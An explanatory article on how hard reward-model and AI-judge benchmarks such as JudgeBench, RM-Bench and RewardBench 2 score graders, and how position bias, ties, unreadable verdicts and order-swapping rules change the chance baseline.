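# Evaluation formats and chance baselines in hard reward model benchmarks

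## Reward models, AI judges and what a chance score means

A reward model benchmark tests models that grade the outputs of language models. Each item consists of a prompt, such as an exam question or a programming task, and two or more responses. The makers of the benchmark label one response as correct or better (the *chosen* response) and another as wrong or worse (the *rejected* response). The grader can be a *reward model*, which gives a response a numerical score, or an *AI judge*, a language model prompted or trained to identify the better response in text or to rate a single one. A grader passes an item when it ranks the chosen response first. Its result is a percentage, which readers compare with the percentage expected from guessing. That baseline depends on how one guesses and how the benchmark calculates the result.

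### Scores and verdicts

Developers train a reward model on preference data, which consists of prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected response. Training adjusts the model so that the chosen response tends to get the higher score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes several uses for the finished model. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards responses that scored well. In rejection sampling, the reward model ranks a batch of responses and developers keep the best as new training data. In best-of-N sampling, which involves no further training, the language model writes N responses to a user's prompt and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

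The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If responses A and B to the same prompt have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that A is the preferred one is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The second form shows that only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and a 4.5 from one reward model can't be compared with a 4.5 from another. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the chosen response. With a gap of 3, this loss is 0.05 if the chosen response has the higher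 score and 3.05 if it has the lower one.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, the physics thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct response says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. One wrong response is identical except that it says "entanglement", a different phenomenon. A second wrong response makes the same mistake and adds a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the three responses scores of 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. With these scores, the formula gives the correct response a 50.25% probability of beating the first wrong response and a 45.5% probability of beating the second. Benchmark accuracy counts the first comparison as a full success and the second as a full failure, although both probabilities are close to 50%.

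An AI judge works from instructions instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, gives sample prompts for the two common set-ups, in which the judge either rates a single response from 1 to 10 or decides which of two responses is better. Prompts vary widely in how much work they demand. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried a bare prompt that allows only the name of the preferred response, and a longer one, from the Arena-Hard chatbot leaderboard, that tells the judge to answer the question itself, compare the responses and then choose one of five verdicts, with a tie in the middle. Developers use AI judges to rank chatbots, supply rewards during training and pick the best of several candidate responses, so their uses overlap with those of reward models.

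A reward model scores each response without seeing the other, so the order of the responses cannot affect the result. A judge that compares responses reads them in one prompt and may prefer one because of where it appears, a tendency called *position bias*. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality. Hard benchmarks are deliberately built from such responses.

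The bias can be large, and its direction varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined judgments of text summaries and isolated the cases in which swapping the order changed the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 of 908 such cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 273 of 329. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases and a weaker bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. The sample is small, but the reversal suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the prompt and the material as well as on the model.

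Published papers use the two names more loosely than this. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), for instance, uses "reward models" for prompted general-purpose models, fine-tuned text-writing judges and numerical scorers, and calls the first two groups "generative". An AI judge can also rate each response alone, as a reward model does, which makes both immune to position bias between the responses. But the judge's scale is coarse, and Malik and colleagues found that such judges often give the same rating to several of the responses they are meant to separate.

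### Three benchmarks and what makes them hard

JudgeBench has 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to the same question. Tan and colleagues took questions with known answers from existing tests, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and kept only those it sometimes but not always answered correctly. Of 1,400 university-level exam questions, 347 met that condition. A second model checked the grading so that no response was marked wrong just for its formatting. The final pairs cover general knowledge (154), reasoning (98), maths (56) and coding (42). Because GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, they are similar in style, and a judge gets little help from recognising a stronger or weaker author. However, the questions were selected because GPT-4o sometimes gets them wrong, which puts it at a disadvantage as a judge.

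RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts: 529 in maths, 441 in safety, 228 in code and 129 in chat. The paper's text gives 183 for chat, but its table gives 129, as does *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). For chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a correct response and then planted a factual error in a copy. For maths and code, they sampled repeatedly until they had one response that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety, the chosen response refuses 284 harmful requests and helps with 157 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Every chosen and rejected response comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other Markdown. The benchmark can therefore pair a plain correct response with a polished wrong one.

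RewardBench 2, from the Allen Institute for AI and Cohere, has 1,865 prompts in six domains: focus (495 prompts, testing whether a response addresses the question asked), factuality (475), safety (450), maths (183), precise instruction following (160) and ties (102). About 70% of the prompts are questions that real users asked chatbots and that no earlier benchmark had published. In five of the domains, each prompt has four responses, one correct and three wrong. In the ties domain, a prompt like "Name a color of the rainbow" has several right answers, and a good reward model should score all of them above every wrong one without scoring any right answer much higher than the others.

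In this field, "hard" refers to correctness that human raters easily miss. Tan and colleagues propose judging responses first on whether they attempt the task, then on factual and logical correctness, and on style only when they are equal on both counts. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is wrong but still beats "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt the task. People can usually see whether a response attempts the task, and they know which style they like. But checking a competition proof or a piece of code takes expertise and time that paid raters seldom have, and under pressure they may favour the response that sounds more plausible or is longer. A benchmark built on their votes would then give judges higher scores for making the same mistakes.

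For this reason the three benchmarks take their labels, where they can, from answer keys, unit tests (short programs that check whether code works) and manual verification. The labels for maths and code are more reliable than those for factuality and safety. In the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, a response is labelled correct when two language models agree that it is, with spot checks by the authors, so a mistake that both models share could end up in the labels. The safety labels depend on written rules about what a model should refuse, and reasonable people could write those rules differently.

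Graders have improved a great deal since these benchmarks appeared. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4o as a judge at 59.8% on JudgeBench, 73.1% on RM-Bench and 64.9% on RewardBench 2. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, reaches 80.8%, 89.8% and 81.1% on the same benchmarks with an ordinary judging prompt. The paper's own system, in which the same model follows a written procedure with checklists and tools, scores 82.1%, 91.5% and 85.0%. A reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series with only 8 billion parameters averages 96.0% on RM-Bench. These graders are clearly not guessing, but it is harder to be sure with weaker graders and on difficult subsets. On precise instruction following, several of the leading reward models in the RewardBench 2 paper score around 40%, which could be poor or respectable depending on what a guesser would have scored.

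### Three judges that know nothing

The *chance level* of a test is the expected score (the average over many repetitions) of a judge whose verdicts carry no information about which response is correct. Calculating it requires specifying how the judge guesses. A convenient choice is a *content-blind judge*, an imaginary judge that ignores correctness and decides by some other rule. Three such judges are enough to show the difficulty.

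By "random guessing", most authors mean a judge that picks each response with equal probability, as a fair coin flip does when there are two. The JudgeBench and RM-Bench papers put random guessing at 50%, and the RewardBench 2 paper puts it at 25%.

A judge may always pick the first response, and some real models nearly do. When Tan and colleagues gave the bare prompt to Mistral-7B, a small open model, it picked the first response in 624 of 700 judgments. It scored 7.43% on JudgeBench under a rule that shows the judge each pair in both orders. With the longer prompt, which permits ties, the same model declared a tie in 618 of 700 judgments and scored 6.57%. Both scores are far below 50%, but the model could have got either one without holding any false beliefs about the questions.

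The last one always picks the longer response, a preference that also appears in the data reward models learn from. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the longer response was the chosen one in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data learn a strong correlation between length and score from this mild imbalance.

One pair consists of the correct response about Schrödinger's cat, which has 24 words, and the longer of the two wrong ones, which has 31. A judge scores 1 for picking the correct response and 0 otherwise.

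| Order in the prompt | Coin flipper | Always first | Always longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response first | 0.5 on average | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong response first | 0.5 on average | 0 | 0 |

None of the three judges uses any physics. When the correct response comes first, the expected score is 0.5 for the judge that picks at random, 1 for the judge that always picks the first response, and 0 for the judge that only counts words. Reversing the order lowers the second judge's score to 0 and doesn't change the other two. A claim that a grader is "near random" on this pair is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of guessing it means. URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the wrong response higher, so it got 0 on this pair, the same as the judge that only counts words.

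When the shorter twin replaces the wrong response, the length rule has to specify how length is measured. Both responses now have 24 words, so a judge that counts words needs another way to choose, perhaps at random. A judge that counts letters picks the correct response, because "superposition" is one letter longer than "entanglement".

A judge that picks the longer response also complicates the definition of chance. If the correct responses in a benchmark tend to be longer, this judge will score above one half, so its verdicts will carry some information about which response is correct, though only through an accident of how the benchmark was built. Tan and colleagues checked for this and found that their correct responses average 562 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and their incorrect ones 561. That removes most of the concern, but a few very long incorrect responses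 could still offset many correct ones that are slightly longer than their partners. Liu and colleagues instead built length differences into RM-Bench deliberately, so that preferring longer responses helps a judge on some pairs and hurts it on others.

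## Pairwise accuracy and the 50% baseline

Pairwise accuracy is the share of chosen-rejected pairs in which a grader prefers the chosen response. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced the first RewardBench in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. The benchmark uses this measure throughout, and a random model scores 50%. That baseline suits reward models, which have no position bias and almost never give two responses the same score, but it can be far off for AI judges.

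### How the first RewardBench calculates a score

An item with prompt $x$, chosen response $y^c$ and rejected response $y^r$ is a win if the reward model's score $r$ is higher for the chosen response. Over $n$ items,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,r(x_i, y_i^c) > r(x_i, y_i^r)\,\right]$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. An AI judge that compares the responses directly wins the item by naming the chosen one. *RMB* (2024), another reward model benchmark, defines accuracy in both of these ways.

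The benchmark has 2,985 prompts in four sections: chat (358), chat hard (456), safety (740) and reasoning (1,431). A fifth section, Prior Sets, collects about 17,200 prompts from older preference datasets. In most sections every prompt counts equally. Reasoning has 984 code prompts and only 447 maths prompts, so Lambert and colleagues raise the weight of maths until the two subjects count the same. In Prior Sets each dataset counts equally, although the smallest has 221 prompts and the largest 9,000. The final score gives Prior Sets half weight because its labels are noisy and its tasks loosely defined:

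$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{chat} + \text{chat hard} + \text{safety} + \text{reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{prior sets}}{4.5}$$

The leaderboard lists a random model at exactly 50.0 in every section. This must be the theoretical expectation, since actual coin flips on 358 chat prompts would typically miss 50 by two or three points. Six real models rank below it. The nearest, at 49.9, is a Pythia model from Contextual AI, with section scores of 74.9, 36.2, 44.6, 41.3 and 55.0. It clearly isn't guessing, since it gets three quarters of the ordinary chat pairs right and nearly two thirds of the chat hard pairs wrong, but these results offset each other in the average.

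Random guessing has an expected score of 50% under any weighting, because it averages 50% in every section. Changing the weights can, however, change the ranking of real models. Some models have no Prior Sets result, so their final score is the average of the other four sections. Prometheus-8x7B-v2.0 is one of them, and its score of 75.3 places it above Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO at 74.8. On the four sections both models completed, Nous-Hermes leads by 77.2 to 75.3.

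### When a guesser scores 50%

Suppose the correct response comes first in a share $f$ of the pairs, and a content-blind judge picks the first response with probability $q$ whatever the pair contains. Its expected accuracy is

$$f q + (1-f)(1-q)$$

This equals one half if $f = 1/2$ or $q = 1/2$, that is, if the layout is balanced or the judge favors neither position. The formula also assumes that the judge gives a usable verdict on every pair.

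The same reasoning applies to other surface features, such as length or caution. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which chooses by length. It averages 46% across five tests of correctness but only 31% on the coding test MBPP-Plus. Reversing its choices on MBPP-Plus would give about 69%, ahead of all but one of the fifteen real entries in the paper's table.

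RewardBench's safety section has a similar shortcut. By the paper's prompt counts, the chosen response is a refusal in 490 of 740 items, so a grader that always preferred the refusal would score 66% and one that never did would score 34%. The weighting is unclear, however. For XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, the paper lists 154 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer, but all eight safety averages that it breaks down by subset match the reverse weights. With those weights, the grader that always preferred refusals would score 79%.

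A score below 50% can therefore be informative. On one chat hard subset, in which the rejected response answers a slightly different instruction, the reward model Starling-RM-7B-alpha gets 23.9% of 92 pairs right. Guessing would very rarely produce a score this low. The model is responding to some feature that the rejected responses have more of, and its choices would be useful if reversed.

### Ties and unusable verdicts

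Ties also lower the score, because the strict inequality in RewardBench's formula counts two equal scores as a loss. A grader that ties on a share $t$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest has an expected accuracy of $(1-t)/2$, which is 40% when 20% of the pairs are ties. A grader that gave every response the same score would get zero, even though it never preferred a wrong response.

Giving half credit for each tie adds $t/2$ to accuracy and returns the guesser to 50%. Excluding ties also gives 50%, since the guesser is right on half of the pairs it decides. But the two methods give different results for a grader with some skill. In *GenArena* (2026), Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct scored the edited images in each pair separately, from 0 to 10. It tied on 23.5% of the pairs, scored the worse image higher on 18.2%, and was correct on the remaining 58.3%.

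| Treatment of ties | Guesser with 20% ties | Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 40% | 58.3% |
| Half credit | 50% | 70.1% |
| Left out | 50% | 76.2% |

The same ratings thus give accuracies almost 18 points apart. Leaving ties out gives the highest accuracy, but it lets a grader raise its score by tying on every difficult pair.

The treatment of ties can change both scores and rankings. Li, He and colleagues (2026) built *IsoVRBench*, a test of reward models for video, from 8,000 pairs in which one video is a deliberately worsened version of the other. They count ties as wrong in their main results and report accuracy on decided pairs separately. The model LiFT ties on 61% of the pairs, and it scores 19.5% when ties count as wrong and 50.7% when they are excluded. A model that tied equally often and guessed on the remaining pairs would also be expected to score 19.5%,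 so LiFT's score reflects chance performance rather than a preference for the worse video, even though it is well below the benchmark's stated chance level of 50%. Excluding ties also moves VisionReward from seventh to second among the nine reward models and PickScore from second to fifth.

For text, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) give ties half credit in *IRPM*, which trains an AI judge to rate each response separately. They describe the result as the accuracy expected from breaking ties at random. Their judge ties on 8.2% of pairs on average, so giving half credit instead of none raises accuracy by about four points. Averaging eight ratings of each response cuts the tie rate to 0.47%, and the rule then makes little difference. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which evaluates generated images, leaves ties out of its main table and gives them half credit in a second one.

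None of these rules counts a tie as correct, because the labels in these benchmarks always mark one response as better. In machine translation, human raters often find two translations equally good, so *Ties Matter* (2023) proposes counting a predicted tie as correct when the human scores are also tied.

Unusable verdicts lower the baseline in the same way. If a share $u$ of a judge's answers are unreadable and count as wrong, a guesser scores $(1-u)/2$. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether 25 AI judges keep their verdicts when the instructions are reworded. Most judges produced few malformed answers, but Claude Sonnet's rate was 43% on the part of one pairwise task that it completed before the API credit ran out. A guesser with that rate would score 28%.

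The causes of an unusable verdict matter too. Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals separately from answers that their software couldn't read. On a task built from passages about COVID-19, Claude Sonnet refused about a quarter of the requests, while most other judges refused none. Experimenters can also cause failures, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports that some reasoning models returned empty answers because the token limit left room only for a score. Half credit would restore the 50% baseline in all these cases, but it would also reward a judge for not answering. If the judge will serve a system that always needs a verdict, counting failures as wrong makes more sense, provided the report gives the failure rate.

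### When the correct response always comes first

If the correct response always comes first, $f = 1$ and the formula reduces to $q$, so a content-blind judge's score is the share of pairs in which it picks the first response. A judge that always answers "A" scores 100%, and one that picks the first response 60% of the time scores 60%. A content-blind judge that favours the second position scores below 50%, and the same bias lowers the score of a judge that has some ability to identify the correct response.

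An earlier version of JudgeSense had this fault. It scored pairwise items for consistency rather than accuracy, and most judges got a perfect score by giving the same verdict under both wordings. A judge that always answers "A" would also get a perfect score. That version was withdrawn, and the rebuilt benchmark has 250 pairwise items on relevance and 130 on preference. Each item now appears in both orders, so always answering "A" scores exactly 0.500.

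Other rules that involve no judgment scored close to 0.5. Picking the longer text scored 0.482 on relevance and 0.508 on preference. Picking the passage that shares more words with the query scored 0.540, which is within the range of chance for the 252 cases that the rule could decide. These checks take little compute, and benchmark authors could easily publish them next to the results of real judges.

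Anand measured how much the order of responses affects real judges' decisions. Four judges compared each of 12 language model systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on the same 24 prompts. Every comparison ran twice in each order, for 4,608 judgments in all. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. The effect varied across systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so subtracting a fixed correction wouldn't remove it. The median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected was smaller, at 7.0 points. Only 15.9% of the papers in the accompanying audit controlled the order of presentation.

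A win rate against a baseline isn't an accuracy, because nobody has established which response is correct, but the size of the position effect is still a rough guide to how much response order could distort accuracy. If a judge picked the correct response 8.6 points more often when it came first than when it came second, always putting it first would overstate the judge's balanced accuracy by half of that, or 4.3 points. The error could well be larger on hard benchmarks, where the responses are closely matched.

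### Three ways to deal with order

The simplest remedy is to draw a random order for each item, as Frick and colleagues do for AI judges. This makes $f$ equal to one half on average, but a particular draw can be lopsided. JudgeBench has 42 coding pairs. If a coin flip decided the order of each, about one draw in twelve would put the correct response first in at least 26 of them, and a judge that always picked the first response would score 62% or more. Using the same draw for every judge gives them all the same test, but a lopsided draw would still favour some judges over others.

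A balanced layout puts the correct response first in exactly half of the items and shows each item once. It needs no more judge calls than a random order, and a judge that always picks the first response scores exactly 50%. But the order must not correlate with anything else in the data. During its rebuild, JudgeSense rotated the wording of the instructions in one fixed pattern and alternated correct and incorrect statements in another. The two patterns coincided, so the answer could be predicted from the wording alone. With either a random or a balanced order, one can compare a judge's accuracy on items where the correct response came first with its accuracy on the others. But these are different items, so the gap mixes position bias with differences in difficulty and doesn't show which individual verdicts depended on the order.

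Running every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes that problem but doubles the number of judgments, since each item serves as its own comparison. The average doesn't distinguish a judge that always picks the first response from one that is right in both orders on half of the pairs and wrong in both orders on the rest. Both score 50%, although only the second judge gives consistent verdicts when the order changes. *Open Rubric System* (2026) treats two conflicting verdicts as a tie, so the score again depends on how ties are counted. Half credit gives the same result as averaging, while no credit amounts to counting every reversed verdict as wrong.

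None of the three remedies separates knowledge from lucky guesses. A judge that knows the answer to 40% of the pairs and picks the first response on the others scores 100% if the correct response always comes first, but its expected score is 70% under any of the remedies. A judge that knows the same 40% and flips a coin for the rest also has an expected score of 70%.

### What a published score needs to state

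Readers can work out the chance level behind a pairwise accuracy, and compare it with other results, if the authors state:

- how they ordered the responses, and whether the judge saw each pair once or twice;
- how often the grader tied, and whether a tie earned no credit, half credit or removal from the total;
- how many verdicts were refusals or unreadable, and how these counted;
- how they weighted the domains, with the number of pairs in each and any domain that a grader skipped.

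## Judging each pair in both orders

JudgeBench shows an AI judge each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and combines the two verdicts into a single mark. A judge that picks the correct response in one order and the wrong one in the other gets no credit for that pair. Averaging the two runs would give it half a mark and keep the chance level at 50%. Under JudgeBench's rule, the chance level is usually lower and depends on how often the judge changes its verdict when the order is reversed.

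### The JudgeBench rule

The procedure for a pair with responses A and B is:

1. Show the judge A first and B second, and record whether it prefers A, prefers B or, if the prompt allows it, declares a tie.
2. Show it B first and A second, and translate the verdict back to the original labels.
3. If both verdicts favour the same response, that response wins. If one verdict favours a response and the other is a tie, that response also wins.
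4. Count the pair as right if the winner is the correct response. If the verdicts contradict each other, or if both are ties, nobody wins and the pair counts as wrong.

Tan and colleagues justify the last step by saying that a judge that gives contradictory verdicts is either guessing or can't reliably tell the responses apart. They run the judges at temperature zero, which removes random variation from the output, so a changed verdict should come from the changed order, though OpenAI's o1 models may have ignored the setting. Reward models can't give contradictory verdicts, so their chance level stays at 50%.

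### What a guesser scores

Suppose a content-blind judge picks the first response with probability $q$ in each run. It is right with probability $q$ when the correct response comes first, and with probability $1-q$ when it comes second. If the runs are independent, the probability of being right in both is

$$q(1-q)$$

A guesser that flips a coin has $q = 0.5$ and scores 25%, the maximum for a guesser. One that picks the first response 80% of the time scores 16%, and one that always picks the same position scores 0. Position bias can therefore only lower a guesser's score, unlike in a single-order test.

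A judge that can't tell which response is correct can still score more than 25% if its two verdicts aren't independent. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response gives the same verdict in both orders. If length is unrelated to correctness in the benchmark, this judge is right twice on half of the pairs and wrong twice on the other half, so it scores 50%.

Both results follow from the same symmetry. If the verdicts carry no information about which response is correct, the winner of a pair is the correct response half the time, so the chance level is half the share of pairs that have a winner. For a judge that never declares a tie, this is half its consistency rate. The chance level is 50% for a judge whose verdicts always agree in both orders, 40% for one whose verdicts agree on 80% of pairs, and 25% for one that flips a coin, since its verdicts agree on half of pairs.

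Ties complicate this, because a tie in one run lets the other run decide the pair alone. Suppose a guesser ties with probability $t$ in each run, independently, and otherwise picks either response with equal probability. It is right in a single run with probability $c = (1-t)/2$. It gets the pair right if it is right twice, or right once and tied once in either order:

$$c^2 + 2ct = \frac{(1-t)(1+3t)}{4}$$

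Without ties, chance accuracy is 25%. It rises to 33.3% when the judge ties on a third of its runs, returns to 25% at two thirds, and then falls towards zero. If the guesser also has a position bias, picking the first response with probability $p_1$ and the second with probability $p_2$, chance accuracy is $p_1 p_2 + t(1-t)$, where $t$ is the probability of a tie on each run.

A guesser that picks the same response in both orders on every pair has an expected score of 50%, and no guesser has a higher expected score. A score clearly above 50% is therefore evidence of some skill. A score between 25% and 50% could come from a fairly consistent judge with no skill or from an inconsistent one with considerable skill, and only the rate of contradictory verdicts can distinguish them.

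### Checking the formulas against real judges

Mistral-7B picked the first response in 624 of 700 runs with the bare prompt, so its $q$ is 0.891 and the formula predicts a score of 9.7%, or about 34 of the 350 pairs. It scored 7.43%, or 26 pairs. The gap of eight pairs is between one and two standard deviations, so it could be due to chance. But the formula also assumes that $q$ is the same for every pair. If the judge's preference for the first response varies between pairs, the expected score falls by the variance of $q$, and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points would explain the gap. Some of the other 76 answers may also have been unreadable, which would lower the expected score too.

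The fit is worse with the longer prompt, under which Mistral-7B declared a tie in 618 runs. The tie formula predicts 10.7%, and the model scored 6.57%. The formula assumes that ties in the two runs are independent, but a judge that ties on a pair in one order probably tends to tie on it in the other. A pair with two ties gets no credit, so this clustering lowers the score.

Tan and colleagues also tested ten fine-tuned judges, language models further trained to compare responses. The table gives the number of ties and invalid answers in 700 runs, the share of inconsistent pairs and the JudgeBench score. The last column shows the result of the formula for a biased guesser, using each judge's own frequencies and treating invalid answers as ties.

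| Judge | Ties | Invalid | Inconsistent pairs | Score | Independent guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 479 | 62 | 29.14% | 13.14% | 18.6% |
| Prometheus2-7b | 0 | 73 | 52.29% | 34.86% | 28.0% |
| Prometheus2-8x7b | 0 | 41 | 40.00% | 40.29% | 27.7% |
| Prometheus2-bgb-8x7b | 0 | 246 | 43.71% | 39.43% | 33.3% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 72 | 0 | 59.71% | 25.14% | 27.9% |
| JudgeLM-13B | 33 | 0 | 54.57% | 26.86% | 27.1% |
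| JudgeLM-33B | 92 | 0 | 38.00% | 35.71% | 29.9% |
| AutoJ | 33 | 0 | 43.71% | 36.57% | 26.8% |
| Skywork-8B | 0 | 0 | 18.86% | 53.43% | 25.0% |
| Skywork-70B | 0 | 0 | 18.29% | 57.43% | 24.7% |

The paper describes every fine-tuned judge except the two from Skywork as significantly below the random baseline, which it puts at 50%. This is misleading for JudgeLM-13B, whose results are almost exactly what guessing would produce. A judge that guessed independently in each order, with the same verdict frequencies, would score 27.1% and contradict itself on 54.6% of pairs. JudgeLM-13B scored 26.86% and contradicted itself on 54.57%.

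That may be due more to the set-up than to the model. JudgeLM and PandaLM have context windows of only 2,048 tokens, which is often too few for the instructions, the question and two long responses. Tan and colleagues therefore cut the beginning of each response and kept the end, where the final answer usually is. As a result, the judges often had to compare two conclusions without all of the reasoning behind them.

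PandaLM scored lower than a guesser that chose each verdict independently, at PandaLM's own frequencies, would. Such a guesser would give differing verdicts on about 50% of pairs, but PandaLM did so on only 29%, so its ties probably cluster on the same pairs, as Mistral's seem to. The paper also uses "inconsistent" broadly. PandaLM named a winner in only 159 runs, so it can't have reversed its choice on more than 79 pairs, or 22.6%. The reported 29.14% must therefore include pairs with a tie or an invalid answer in one run and a different result in the other. Some of those pairs count as right, so halving the consistency rate doesn't give the chance level for judges that tie.

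It is less clear how the paper scores invalid answers, because its written rule doesn't cover pairs with an invalid answer in one run and a valid one in the other. The paper reports 215 invalid answers for Prometheus2-bgb-8x7b in its text but 246 in its table, and only 246 makes the table row add up to 700. From the counts, this judge gave the same valid verdict twice on at most 150 pairs, yet it got 138 pairs right. If one invalid answer made the whole pair count as wrong, at least 92% of the judge's stable verdicts would have been correct, compared with about two thirds for the closely related Prometheus2-8x7b. More likely, an invalid answer is treated like a tie, and the valid verdict decides the pair.

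A judge can score above the chance level in the last column through skill or through stable preferences unrelated to correctness. The Skywork judges never tie or give invalid answers, so the consistency rule applies to them directly. Skywork-8B is consistent on 81.14% of pairs, which gives a chance level of 40.6%. Its score of 53.43% is almost 13 points higher.

### Was GPT-4o guessing?

With the bare prompt, GPT-4o judged 178 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs correctly (50.86%), which Tan and colleagues call no better than random guessing. That is true if the guesser picks the same response in both orders, because it would then be expected to get 175 pairs right, and a difference of three is not meaningful. But a guesser that flips a coin in each run would be expected to get only 87 or 88 pairs right, about half as many as GPT-4o.

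It is more relevant to compare GPT-4o with a guesser that contradicts itself equally often. The bare prompt allows no ties, so GPT-4o's chance level is half its consistency rate, which is the share of pairs where it gives the same verdict in both orders. The paper's inconsistency table covers only the fine-tuned judges, so it omits this rate for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o contradicted itself on 20% of pairs, for example, its chance level was 40%. It was then wrong in both orders on 29.14% of pairs and picked the correct response on 64% of the pairs where it was consistent. The paper's statement holds only if GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders on practically every pair. That is unlikely, since even the Skywork judges, which were trained for this task, contradicted themselves on more than 18%.

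The same issue affects the paper's comparison between judging answers and producing them. The paper argues that verifying a solution should be easier than finding one, partly because guessing between two candidates already yields 50%. It reports that GPT-4o solves 54.57% of the problems and judges 56.57% of the pairs correctly with the longer prompt, and concludes that the two abilities are closely linked. But the model had to solve each problem only once, whereas it had to pick the correct answer in both orders of each pair, or in one order with a tie in the other. Averaging the two runs would probably have raised the judging score and made verification look easier relative to solving.

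### Other ways to score two runs

Papers that run both orders don't all combine the verdicts in the same way. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, use what they call consistent accuracy. If $v(x_i)$ is the response that the judge chooses on item $i$, $v(\bar{x}_i)$ its choice after the swap, and $y_i^c$ the correct response, then

$$\text{consistent accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,v(x_i) = y_i^c \ \text{and}\ v(\bar{x}_i) = y_i^c\,\right]$$

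This equals the JudgeBench score if the judge can't tie and every answer is readable. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same measure and call it position-consistent accuracy.

Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, apply this requirement to judges that may tie, so a pair counts as wrong if the judge is right in one order and ties in the other. The paper is about goal-reversed prompting, which asks the judge for the worse response instead of the better one, but it also re-evaluates several JudgeBench judges with the usual question. Claude 3 Haiku scores 16.00%, compared with 33.14% in the JudgeBench paper, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scores 23.43% instead of 39.71%. GPT-4o-mini falls only from 50.00% to 48.29%. If the verdicts were the same in both papers, each drop would equal the share of pairs with one right verdict and one tie, but Song, Zheng and Luo say that the stricter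 rule is only one reason for the differences. The six judges in both papers rank the same, but the gap between best and worst grows from 31 points to 44.

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces JETTS, a benchmark that tests how well judges select responses. The judge compares every pair among ten responses in both orders. A response that wins in both orders gets one point and its rival gets none. If the verdicts conflict, each gets half a point. The response with the most points is selected. JETTS doesn't use these points to calculate accuracy, but the same rule can score a labelled pair.

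The table below applies the three rules to ten invented pairs. JETTS instructs its judges not to declare ties, so the table extends its rule to give half a point to any pair for which the judge does not pick the same response in both runs.

| Verdicts in the two runs | Pairs | JudgeBench | Right in both | Half points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and right | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right and tie | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
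| Right and wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tie and tie | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **10** | **60%** | **40%** | **65%** |

The column "Right in both" covers the rules used by Singh, Whitehouse, Song and their co-authors. A single run could give an even wider range. If the judge were right on the mixed pairs only when the correct response came first, it would score 80% in that order and 40% in the other, counting ties as wrong.

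The three rules also have different chance levels:

| Content-blind judge | JudgeBench | Right in both | Half points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin in each run | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Ties on a third of runs, otherwise flips a coin | 33.3% | 11.1% | 50% |
| Always picks the first response | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Never changes its mind | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Half points keep the baseline at 50% for every guesser. The other two rules give the same baseline if the guesser never declares a tie, but if it declares a tie in a third of its runs, one baseline is three times the other. So when a judge can declare ties, readers need to know which rule produced its "accuracy in both orders".

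### The case for punishing reversals

When an evaluator judges each pair in only one order, the score can depend heavily on which order it is. In a test by Whitehouse and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 67.4% of the JudgeBench pairs right in one order and 42.3% in the other. Its order-swapped accuracy was 32.3%.

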